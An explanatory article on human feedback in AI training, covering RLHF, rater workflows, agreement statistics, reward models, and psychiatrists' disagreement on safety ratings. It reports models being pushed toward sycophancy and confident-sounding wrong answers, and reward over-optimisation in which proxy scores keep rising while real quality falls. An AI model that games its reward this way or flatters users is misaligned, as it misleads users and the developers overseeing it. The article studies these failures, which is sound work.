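# Human feedback in the training and release of AI systems: what human raters can and cannot catch

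## Where people enter the making of an AI model

Human feedback is the use of people's judgements to train an AI model and to decide whether it is fit for release. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model first learns to predict text, which alone does not make it a good assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore pay people to write sample answers and to compare the model's answers. They also hire people to provoke failures, and after release they record how users react.

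The workforce is large and mostly unseen. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' conversations and rate the replies. Some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document described in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

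### Early history

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and in RLHF the reward comes from a prediction of what people would prefer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. They asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the system was trained to score well on the predictions. People judged less than 1% of the system's behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do backflips, which are hard to specify in a formula, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in under an hour. In *Training language models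 to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a language model that had to follow many kinds of written instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. They preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the older GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger.

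### One development cycle

Pretraining comes first. The model goes through a large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For GPT-6 Astra, which reached the European market in September 2026, the text came to more than 10 trillion tokens, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). One person reading full time would need something like 250,000 years to read that much, so raters don't judge individual pages. People take part as authors of the text and as engineers who choose the sources and set the automatic filters for quality and safety.

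Fine-tuning on example answers comes next. People write the replies a model should give to a set of prompts, and the model is trained to produce similar replies. The InstructGPT team used about 13,000 prompts for this. The examples for ChatGPT now come from existing models as well as human writers, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For harder subjects, developers look for specialists. In CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, the recruiting firm Mercor reports paying an average of $105 an hour for AI training work. One of its listings offers up to $350 to someone with expertise in psychiatry, who would design clinical scenarios and check a model's answers against evidence-based standards. Generalists get $50 for work that includes looking for errors in AI search results.

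In the reinforcement learning step, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Raters, whom developers pay to judge answers by written guidelines, influence this step mainly through preference comparisons, judgements that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Developers train a reward model on these comparisons, and it then scores far more answers than any person could read. Its score is seldom the only signal. OpenAI also considers whether answers are correct and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit the Model Spec, its published standard of behaviour. The developer chooses how much each signal counts, so another signal can outweigh a rater's view even when the rater is right.

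Project Lily gives an idea of what a rater has on the screen. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the reviewer reads an excerpt from a real conversation, from which software has tried to strip names and addresses, together with a summary of the user's past interactions with ChatGPT. The reviewer writes down what the user was trying to do, then critiques several versions of the reply and rates them from one to seven. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to become less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests, and also to use fewer emojis and a more restrained tone. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, hires crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, as it states in the system card for its 2026 model Claude Opus 5. (A system card is a report on a model's abilities and safety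 that comes out with the model.)

Once a candidate model exists, the developer tests it. People's judgements at this stage usually change the model only indirectly, because the developer uses them to decide what to fix or whether to hold back the release. Many of the tests are automatic, but experienced OpenAI staff also spend a good deal of time talking to each new model to see whether its behaviour feels right, which they call a vibe check. Red teamers try to make the model misbehave so that they can find its faults before other people do. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used internal and external testers and automated attackers.

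Anthropic ran only automatic tests for chemical and biological risks on Claude Opus 5, without expert red teaming, because it found that the model did not exceed the abilities of another of its models, Claude Mythos 5. The tests still included a comparison with people, in which Anthropic compared the model's scores on an RNA design task with those of 57 specialists who had attempted the same task. Outside organisations also judge models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, these organisations can see training data, source code and intermediate versions of a model, which is far more than an ordinary red teamer can see.

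A developer may run an A/B test on a candidate that passes, giving it to a small, randomly chosen share of users and comparing their behaviour with that of the rest. These users follow no guidelines, and many don't know they are judging anything. They see replies to their own questions and leave user signals: a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a choice between two replies side by side, or just a continued conversation. The developer looks at the totals when deciding whether to launch.

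Release can come in stages. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company lets employees use a model for practical work before releasing it to the public, and requires a safety review before each step. After public release, many more people judge the model, and the developer monitors it for problems. In April 2025, after two days of monitoring that included user feedback, OpenAI concluded that an update to its GPT-4o model had gone wrong and restored the earlier version. Members of the public also judge models on ranking sites, where they read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that customers and developers consult.

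Developers then train the next version partly on data from earlier ones. Depending on users' settings, OpenAI may train on conversations from ChatGPT and from Codex, its coding tool. It also used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate training data for GPT-6 Astra. If raters had taught those older models a habit, good or bad, the new model could learn it from that data without any rater seeing it again.

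### Agreement, correctness and the question asked

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong, or be right about something irrelevant. Suppose a chatbot states the wrong dose of a medicine in a calm and friendly way, and a developer asks two raters to score the tone. Both give it six out of seven, but nobody asked them about the dose, which is what matters to the patient. If someone had, they might well have accepted it, since neither is a pharmacist.

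According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, reviewers on Project Lily judge whether a reply answers the question and whether it flatters or patronises the user, but they do not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. Other teams probably check the facts, but a high score from a Lily reviewer is not much evidence that an answer is true.

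The raters in Ouyang and colleagues' study had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the writer wanted. The team at first asked them whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because raters had to speculate too much about how somebody would use the text. The team replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether an answer denigrated a protected class or contained violent content. These questions are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the developer wants to know. They are easier to answer, but they miss any harm they don't cover. During training the raters put helpfulness first, while in the final evaluation they prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness, which the researchers said were what they really cared about.

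What raters can catch also depends on how much of the conversation they see. In a November 2026 paper, described by Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A model can respond properly at first and then supply harmful information after the user reframes the request a few times. Raters who see only the first reply cannot catch this, no matter how many of them there are.

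### Measures of agreement and error

The simplest measure of agreement is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It was 72.6% among the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data and 77.3% in a separate group who produced none of it. Its weakness is that people who label at random also agree some of the time, and very often when one label is much more common than the other.

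Take two raters who each mark 90% of answers safe. If they did this without reading a word, they would both say "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the answers and both say "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance alone gives 82% agreement. Now suppose that they do read the answers and agree on 88%. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was available beyond chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

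A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In a batch of 100 answers, the two raters' verdicts would look like this:

| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: safe** | 84 | 6 |
| **Rater A: unsafe** | 6 | 4 |

Each rater flags ten answers, and they have only four in common. Since the raters' task is to find the unsafe answers, the low kappa is a fairer description of their agreement than the 88%. But kappa also depends on how often the raters flag answers. If each had marked half the answers safe, the same 88% would have given a kappa of 0.76, so it is risky to compare kappas between a set of answers where harm is rare and one where it is common. The InstructGPT figure of 72.6% looks better once chance agreement is taken into account. Raters choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time, so 72.6% gives a kappa of about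 0.45, leaving ties aside.

Cohen's kappa handles two raters and treats every disagreement alike. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with missing data, and with scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. On a scale from one to seven, for example, a six against a seven can count for much less than a one against a seven. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the 100 answers in the table, alpha is 0.34, practically the same as kappa.

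For numerical scores researchers often use the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers themselves:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance from raters + leftover noise)

The rater term accounts for some people being consistently harsher or milder than others, and analysts leave it out when only the order of the answers matters. If half of the variation comes from the answers, the correlation is 0.5 for a single rater and 0.8 for the average of four raters, because their independent errors partly cancel out.

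All of these figures measure inter-rater reliability, which is how much more often different raters give an item the same judgement than they would by chance. A low value can have several causes, and the figure alone does not show which one applies. The raters may have different values, or the guidelines may be poor. One Project Lily reviewer complained that the instructions kept changing and often contradicted themselves. Some raters also do not try. Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. That assumption does not cover a contractor who told the news site 404 Media, in remarks relayed by IBTimes Australia, that they either chose at random or picked the worst answer on purpose. A deliberately reversed choice does more than add noise, because it cancels an honest one.

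Measuring whether raters are right requires a different kind of measure, and answers that have been independently verified as right or wrong, such as answers to mathematics problems with known solutions. One such measure is the false positive rate, which here means the share of wrong answers that people accept as correct. Suppose a rater judges 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and accepts all the right ones and ten of the wrong ones. The rater's verdicts are correct 90% of the time, but the false positive rate is 50%. If a second rater accepted the same 90 answers, the two would agree on every item and their kappa would be 1.

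## How a rater's judgement becomes a training signal

Two reports by Cox, published on 404 Media in September 2026, describe rating work at OpenAI in detail. Contractors on Project Lily pick their tasks from a dashboard and sum up each user's request in one sentence. According to Clubic's *Oui, il y a vraiment des humains chez OpenAI*, they then compare four replies from ChatGPT and must note at least three points that match or break the behaviour OpenAI wants. They give marks on a seven-point scale, from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve), and justify them in writing.

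Under the instruction guide, replies should offer "helpful and accurate assistance" in a clear, natural and suitably warm style. Some rules are easy to apply. For example, according to Tom's Hardware, ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but not that it likes to do something "as a chef", because it has never been a chef. Warmth is harder to judge, and two careful people could easily give the same reply a 4 and a 6. The contractors mostly don't have to check facts, but they take particular care with medical, legal or financial replies that give no sources, according to Clubic.

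Because the rating guidelines keep changing, raters may have followed different rules when they gave a score of 5 in August and a 5 in October. If so, a model trained on both scores learns a mixture that matches neither version of the guidelines.

A developer can train on such marks directly or turn them into preference comparisons. Marks of 6, 5, 5 and 2 for four replies give five comparisons with a winner and one tie. The conversion discards the written critique and the size of the gap between marks, so a 6 against a 2 counts the same as a 6 against a 5.

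### From comparisons to scores

The usual route from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%.

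The reward model has to estimate these scores. It is often a language model with an added output that gives a single number for a prompt and an answer, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes. For each comparison, training computes a loss, a measure of how badly the scores fit the rater's choice:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.69 if the two answers have the same score, 0.13 if the chosen answer is two points ahead, and 2.13 if it is two points behind. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all comparisons, so the choices it predicts worst change it most. The textbook warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The loss treats that choice like any other, because the formula does not include whether the chosen answer was true.

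Suppose that many raters judge the same pair and a share p of them choose A. The loss is then lowest when

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Training turns the raters' votes into this reward gap. A real reward model has to fit thousands of pairs at once and will not match each of them exactly, but the formula gives the target.

The reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them. The model therefore can't learn from comparisons alone whether both answers were excellent or both were dreadful. For the same reason, a harsh rater does little harm if they are equally harsh on every answer. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains reward models on graded ratings, found performance almost unchanged when the noise was a systematic shift of this kind.

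The Bradley-Terry model also makes assumptions about people that don't always hold. A rater might choose A over B for its accuracy, B over C because it is shorter, and C over A because it is friendlier. No three scores can reproduce all of those choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people also differ. A 70% share for A could mean that everybody leans mildly towards A, or that 70% of people firmly want A and 30% firmly want B. Choices between two answers can't separate these cases, and identifying the groups takes rankings of at least three answers. Four marked replies, as in Project Lily, contain that kind of information, provided the developer doesn't break them into pairs first.

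### What the training maximises

With the reward model in place, the developer trains the language model itself to write answers that score well. The standard objective has two parts:

maximise: average reward − λ × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model has drifted from the starting model. It is calculated by dividing the new model's probability of writing an answer by the starting model's, taking the logarithm, and averaging over many answers that the new model writes. An answer whose probability has risen from 1% to 10% contributes ln 10 ≈ 2.3. With a penalty weight λ of 0.1, that answer needs 0.23 points of extra reward to offset the penalty. The penalty is used because the reward model learned from ordinary answers, and its scores are less trustworthy for answers unlike those.

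For a fixed reward model, the objective has an exact solution, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use to trace what happens to a bias in the ratings. The ideal model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/λ) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. For two answers this means:

new odds of A against B = starting odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/λ)

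If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer and λ is 1, the new model reproduces the raters' split. If 60% of them chose B, it writes B 1.5 times as often as A. With λ at 0.1, the odds of B over A become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so a modest majority among raters can become near-uniform behaviour in the model. Real training stops short of the ideal solution, so these figures only give an idea of how strong the effect can be.

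### Random and shared errors

If 70% of raters choose a correct answer A over a confident but wrong answer B, the reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 in A's favour.

If a fifth of the labels are coin flips from raters who were tired or clicked through, A's share falls to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 66%, and the gap shrinks to ln(0.66/0.34) = 0.66. The gap is still positive, so training still favours the correct answer.

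Suppose instead that half of the raters, rather than flipping coins, go by confident tone and choose B 90% of the time. A's share is now 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 40%, the gap is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, and training favours the wrong answer. The gap is zero when one third of raters go by tone, and any larger share makes it negative.

| Raters | Share choosing A | Reward gap | Odds A : B if λ = 1 | Odds A : B if λ = 0.1 |
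|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judge the content | 70% | 0.85 | 2.3 : 1 | 4,800 : 1 |
| One label in five is a coin flip | 66% | 0.66 | 1.9 : 1 | 760 : 1 |
| Half go by confident tone | 40% | −0.41 | 1 : 1.5 | 1 : 58 |

More data helps only with the coin flips. With 100 labels, the observed share will usually lie within nine points of 66%, and with 10,000, within one point, so the developer becomes more certain that A is ahead. But if half of the raters go by tone, more labels make the developer more certain that B is ahead. A then has about a one in six chance of winning a majority of ten labels by luck, and practically no chance with a thousand.

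Checking how often raters agree can make this worse. On this question, two raters who judge the content agree 58% of the time, while two who go by tone agree 82% of the time. A developer who kept the raters who agreed most often would therefore keep those who go by tone.

Corrections for noise have a similar weakness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains one for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. If a known share ε of labels is reversed at random, the correction subtracts their expected effect from the loss. For our pair of answers it amounts to

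corrected share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Replacing a fifth of the labels with coin flips reverses a tenth of them, so ε is 0.1 and the corrected share is (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8 = 70%, the original figure. The guide puts most real noise between 5% and 20%. If ε reaches 50%, the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information about the raters' preferences. But applying the same correction to the 40% that comes from raters who go by tone gives 37.5%, which is even further from the truth.

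Reward models tolerate a lot of randomness in their training labels in practice. *Beyond Binary Preferences* replaced growing shares of the labels with random ones and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a benchmark on which guessing scores about 0.5. The score was 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random, 0.757 with half and 0.722 with three quarters. It fell close to the guessing level, at 0.532, only when all the labels were random. The losses were larger in the categories for difficult conversations and reasoning, where developers presumably most want good human judgement.

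Raters are more likely to make mistakes on some pairs of answers than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a reversed label as depending on the content of the two answers and the relation between them, which is more realistic than assuming every label is equally likely to be reversed. If the mistakes are mostly in the same direction, they no longer cancel out.

### Evidence for the pull of a confident tone

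The 90% in the example is invented, but the effect is real. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowd workers score answers overall and another mark specific errors in them. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, even though the people marking errors had noticed them.

The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or hesitantly. To estimate the true error rates, they checked samples of the answers themselves. Raters missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive. They saw more factual errors in hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the hesitant answers were shorter and claimed less. Across all answers, assertiveness and perceived quality had a correlation of 0.68.

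That correlation doesn't show which causes which, because good answers may also sound more assured. The comparison of error rates is better evidence, although the researchers acted as their own experts. They also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Command, which wasn't, at the same level of quality. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only a hint that training on preferences raises confidence faster than quality.

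Time pressure probably makes raters rely even more on tone, because they can judge it in a second, while looking up a fact may take ten minutes. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports that the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 platform workers, nearly all of whom described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert on a project for a leading AI lab describes how the client drastically cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. The project's workforce tripled at the same time. Having three times as many raters would reduce random error, but it would not remove the error they share when a deadline pushes them all towards the same shortcut.

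Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a related mechanism. Raters under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse and self-harm, might come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, and strain raises their preference for such a reply by 15 percentage points. An even split then becomes 53% to 47%, a reward gap of only 0.12. With λ at 0.1, even that gap produces odds of 3.3 to 1 in favour of the supportive reply.

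A large workforce can provide less independent information than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 raters working independently. All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters, and most of the public evidence on strain comes from content moderation, where people remove harmful posts, rather than from preference comparisons.

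### How labels go bad

For the second September report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said people had been fired for using AI to do their work. One said colleagues used it "all the time" and that almost nothing else got people removed so quickly. Another contractor, who had used AI, shared a dismissal letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, the firm that employed two of Cox's sources, said it removes people as soon as it confirms such use.

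Contractors who use chatbots to judge replies are difficult to catch. Some contractors check the others' work, and they are told not to use AI detection software because it is unreliable. They look instead for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work, and they must not tell a suspect which signs they noticed. Most of these signs are in the written comments, so a contractor who asked a chatbot which reply was better, waited a few minutes and then wrote the comment by hand would show hardly any of them.

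The damage depends on how contractors use the AI. Many of their mistakes cancel out when each contractor makes different ones, but if a hundred contractors ask the same chatbot, their labels will repeat its mistakes and agree with each other. Developers sometimes choose to use AI graders, in which case they know which labels came from a model and can test it. If contractors use a chatbot without telling them, developers would count the labels as independent human judgements.

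The contractor who sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating. The arithmetic supports this. If one rater in 300 always reverses their choice, A's share in the example falls from 70% to 69.9%. If a fifth of all raters did so, the share would fall to 62% and the gap to 0.49. If the same number flipped coins instead, the gap would be 0.66. This assumes that the other raters judge the same pair or similar ones. If only the saboteur sees an unusual question, there may be no other ratings to offset theirs.

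A developer who records which rater gave which label can do better. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes models that give every rater k a trust value α, which multiplies the difference between the hidden scores:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(α_k × (r_A − r_B))

A reliable rater has a positive α, a random one has an α near zero, and one who reverses every choice has a negative α, which lets the model reverse their labels and use them. The contractor in Cox's report mixed random choices with deliberately bad ones, so their α would probably be slightly below zero. Raters who go by tone are harder to handle, because the method estimates reliability largely from how well each rater's choices fit a common set of scores. If enough raters share the same bias, the common scores will contain it.

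### What a committee of reward models found

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) examined Anthropic-HH, a widely used public dataset of human choices between two answers, with one part about helpfulness and the other about harmlessness. They scored the answers with eight reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench and counted how many gave the human's choice the higher score. All eight did in 37% of comparisons, one to three did in 19%, and none did in 7%. Mismatches were more common for harmlessness, where at most three models scored the human's choice higher in 39% of comparisons, than for helpfulness, where the figure was 21%.

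Some of the labels look like plain mistakes. For example, one user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas, and the rater preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

To find out why labels were unreliable, the researchers drew 160 comparisons, 40 from each of four levels of committee support, and had three people judge each one again and explain their reasons. Unlike the original raters, these people could also answer that both replies were good or both were bad. The researchers identified six sources of problems, and the table gives each source's share within three groups of problem cases.

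| Source of unreliability | No reward model supports the label, and the new judges reject it | New judges find both replies bad | New judges disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake by the original rater | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question is a matter of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| People value different qualities | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| People draw the line in different places | 6% | 0% | 37% |
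| Harmful advice in both replies | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both replies | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Mistakes dominate only in the first group, which is small. Even if 64% of all the labels that no reward model supported were mistakes, they would make up under 5% of the dataset. Much of the rest isn't due to carelessness. When a user asks for travel tips and one reply suggests shopping and the other a zoo, there is no correct choice. When both replies explain how to cheat in an exam, the rater still has to choose one, and the reward model learns to treat that reply as better. Yeh and colleagues recommend adding a "both are bad" option. In Project Lily, a contractor can express this by giving all four replies a 1.

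The committee seems a reasonable standard for the most lopsided cases, because the more reward models supported a label, the more often the three new judges supported it too. But the reward models were themselves trained on preference data, and all eight can share an error, as human raters can. If all of them had learned to prefer long or confident answers, a human who correctly chose a short, hesitant one would count as unreliable. The models also had no way to mark both replies as bad, and they differed widely among themselves. A label that four models supported and four opposed still counted as "high agreement". Over a quarter of the labels had little or no support, but that figure measures disagreement between people and these reward models and should not be read as an error rate.

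The researchers then cleaned the dataset by reversing the labels that no reward model supported and removing the harmlessness comparisons with low support. They kept the rest, including differences of taste. A model trained on the cleaned data won or tied against one trained on the original data on 77% of 100 test prompts. GPT-4o, an AI model, judged the responses, and a further test used another reward model. Accuracy in predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but each model had its own test set, and labels cleaned by a committee of models are easier to predict. Cleaning clearly brought the trained model closer to what other AI models score highly. The comparison used no human raters, so it doesn't show whether people would have liked the model better.

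### When the score keeps rising

A reward model predicts how raters would judge answers that none of them has seen, so it is only a proxy for their judgement, even if its labels are flawless. Training favours answers with high scores, and some answers score highly because the prediction is wrong. Over-optimisation means continuing to raise the score after real quality has stalled or started to fall.

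Measuring how far a reward model's scores diverge from the true quality of answers during training would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised language models to score highly on the proxies. Because they could also compute the gold score at any time, they could track how the proxy scores diverged from it.

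They tried two ways of optimising. One was reinforcement learning. In the other, called best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple formulas fitted the gold score R:

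best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The starting model has a score of zero. The number α reflects how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the damage builds up. For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Beyond that, if the formula still holds, the model is worse than the starting model, even though its proxy score is higher than at any earlier point.

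Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed that it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models did better, and so did those trained on more comparisons. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Performance improved smoothly with the size of the reward model, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments produced no explicit law for the number of comparisons. A developer therefore can't use these curves to calculate how many more ratings would move the peak by a given amount. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect, since models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same distance from the start.

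The penalty for drifting made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training early would have, but at any given distance the answers were no better than without the penalty. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what random error can and cannot explain. Suppose that the proxy is the true score plus independent noise. Under fairly general conditions, selecting for a high proxy score then brings a fixed fraction of the expected improvement:

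fraction = variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, a two-point rise in proxy score brings a one-point rise in real quality. As with the coin flips, this kind of noise shrinks the gain but doesn't reverse it, so it can't explain why the quality curve turns downwards. The researchers think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after the extra text stops being useful. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

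Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. The study measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Correcting for length didn't eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

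Developers can collect fresh comparisons on the model's newest answers and train a new reward model on them before continuing. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd ln k, if α and β stay the same throughout. Four rounds instead of one would add about 1.39 × βd. The calculation must fail at some point, because otherwise ever shorter rounds would raise the score without limit.

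In all of these experiments the gold model was right by definition, so over-optimisation happened even without errors from tiredness, changing guidelines or mistaking confidence for knowledge. Human raters add their own errors, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their study. Fresh comparisons can correct a reward model that wrongly predicts what raters prefer, but if the raters themselves prefer the confident wrong answer, each new round will train the reward model to score it highly too.

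## How far raters agree on what is safe

Developers have to rely on people's judgement, preferably that of specialists, to decide whether a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user is safe, because there is no correct answer to look up. Those judgements are useful only if other specialists would largely agree with them.

### Three psychiatrists, one rubric

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested how far three certified psychiatrists agreed when rating AI answers. The researchers wrote 90 prompts in which an imaginary user describes a problem such as psychosis, heavy drinking or suicidal thoughts, in more or less direct language. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every prompt, giving 360 answers. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the rubric, rating practice examples and discussing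 their differences. Each then rated every answer on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it. They used a scale from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with a written description of each point.

The table gives the intraclass correlation for one rater's scores and for the average of all three raters' scores. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. Values below 0.40 are poor by a common guideline. The last three columns show each psychiatrist's average score.

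| Quality | One rater | Average of three | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
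| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The correlations for harm are low partly because all three psychiatrists thought most of the answers were fairly safe. When answers differ so little, even small disagreements make up most of the variation in the ratings. The correlations would probably have been higher if more of the answers had been plainly dangerous.

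Raters disagreed most on some of the gravest topics. Jafari and colleagues measured how far the three scores for an answer lay from their average (scores of 3, 4 and 5, for instance, give 0.67). The figure was 0.598 for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, against 0.461 for ADHD. The researchers call suicide and self-harm the most divisive category, although the figure for answers about hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602. Seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm.

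Interviews afterwards showed that the psychiatrists had been looking for different things. A first considered whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly generous if it couldn't. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, so B counted a safe reply as a failure if it was cold enough to make someone close the chat. C considered how a reply would work in different cultures and for users whose circumstances the chatbot can't know.

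The raters disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot explains its limits and refers people to professionals. Rater A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy. Rater C gave a high mark only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did this, and C gave 332 of the 360 a 2.

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which is worse than chance. Alpha also counts differences in strictness, so a negative value doesn't mean that the psychiatrists ranked the answers in opposite orders. Suppose three raters each use only one score, and each uses a different one. Two scores for the same answer then always differ, while two scores picked at random from the full set match a third of the time. Alpha is about −0.5, although these raters haven't ranked the answers at all.

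Rater C gave high scores on the harm scales, where a 5 means no harm. Unless C misread the scales, C saw the least danger of the three raters and was strict mainly about disclaimers and empathy. Jafari and colleagues instead interpret C's high scores as meaning that C saw the most danger.

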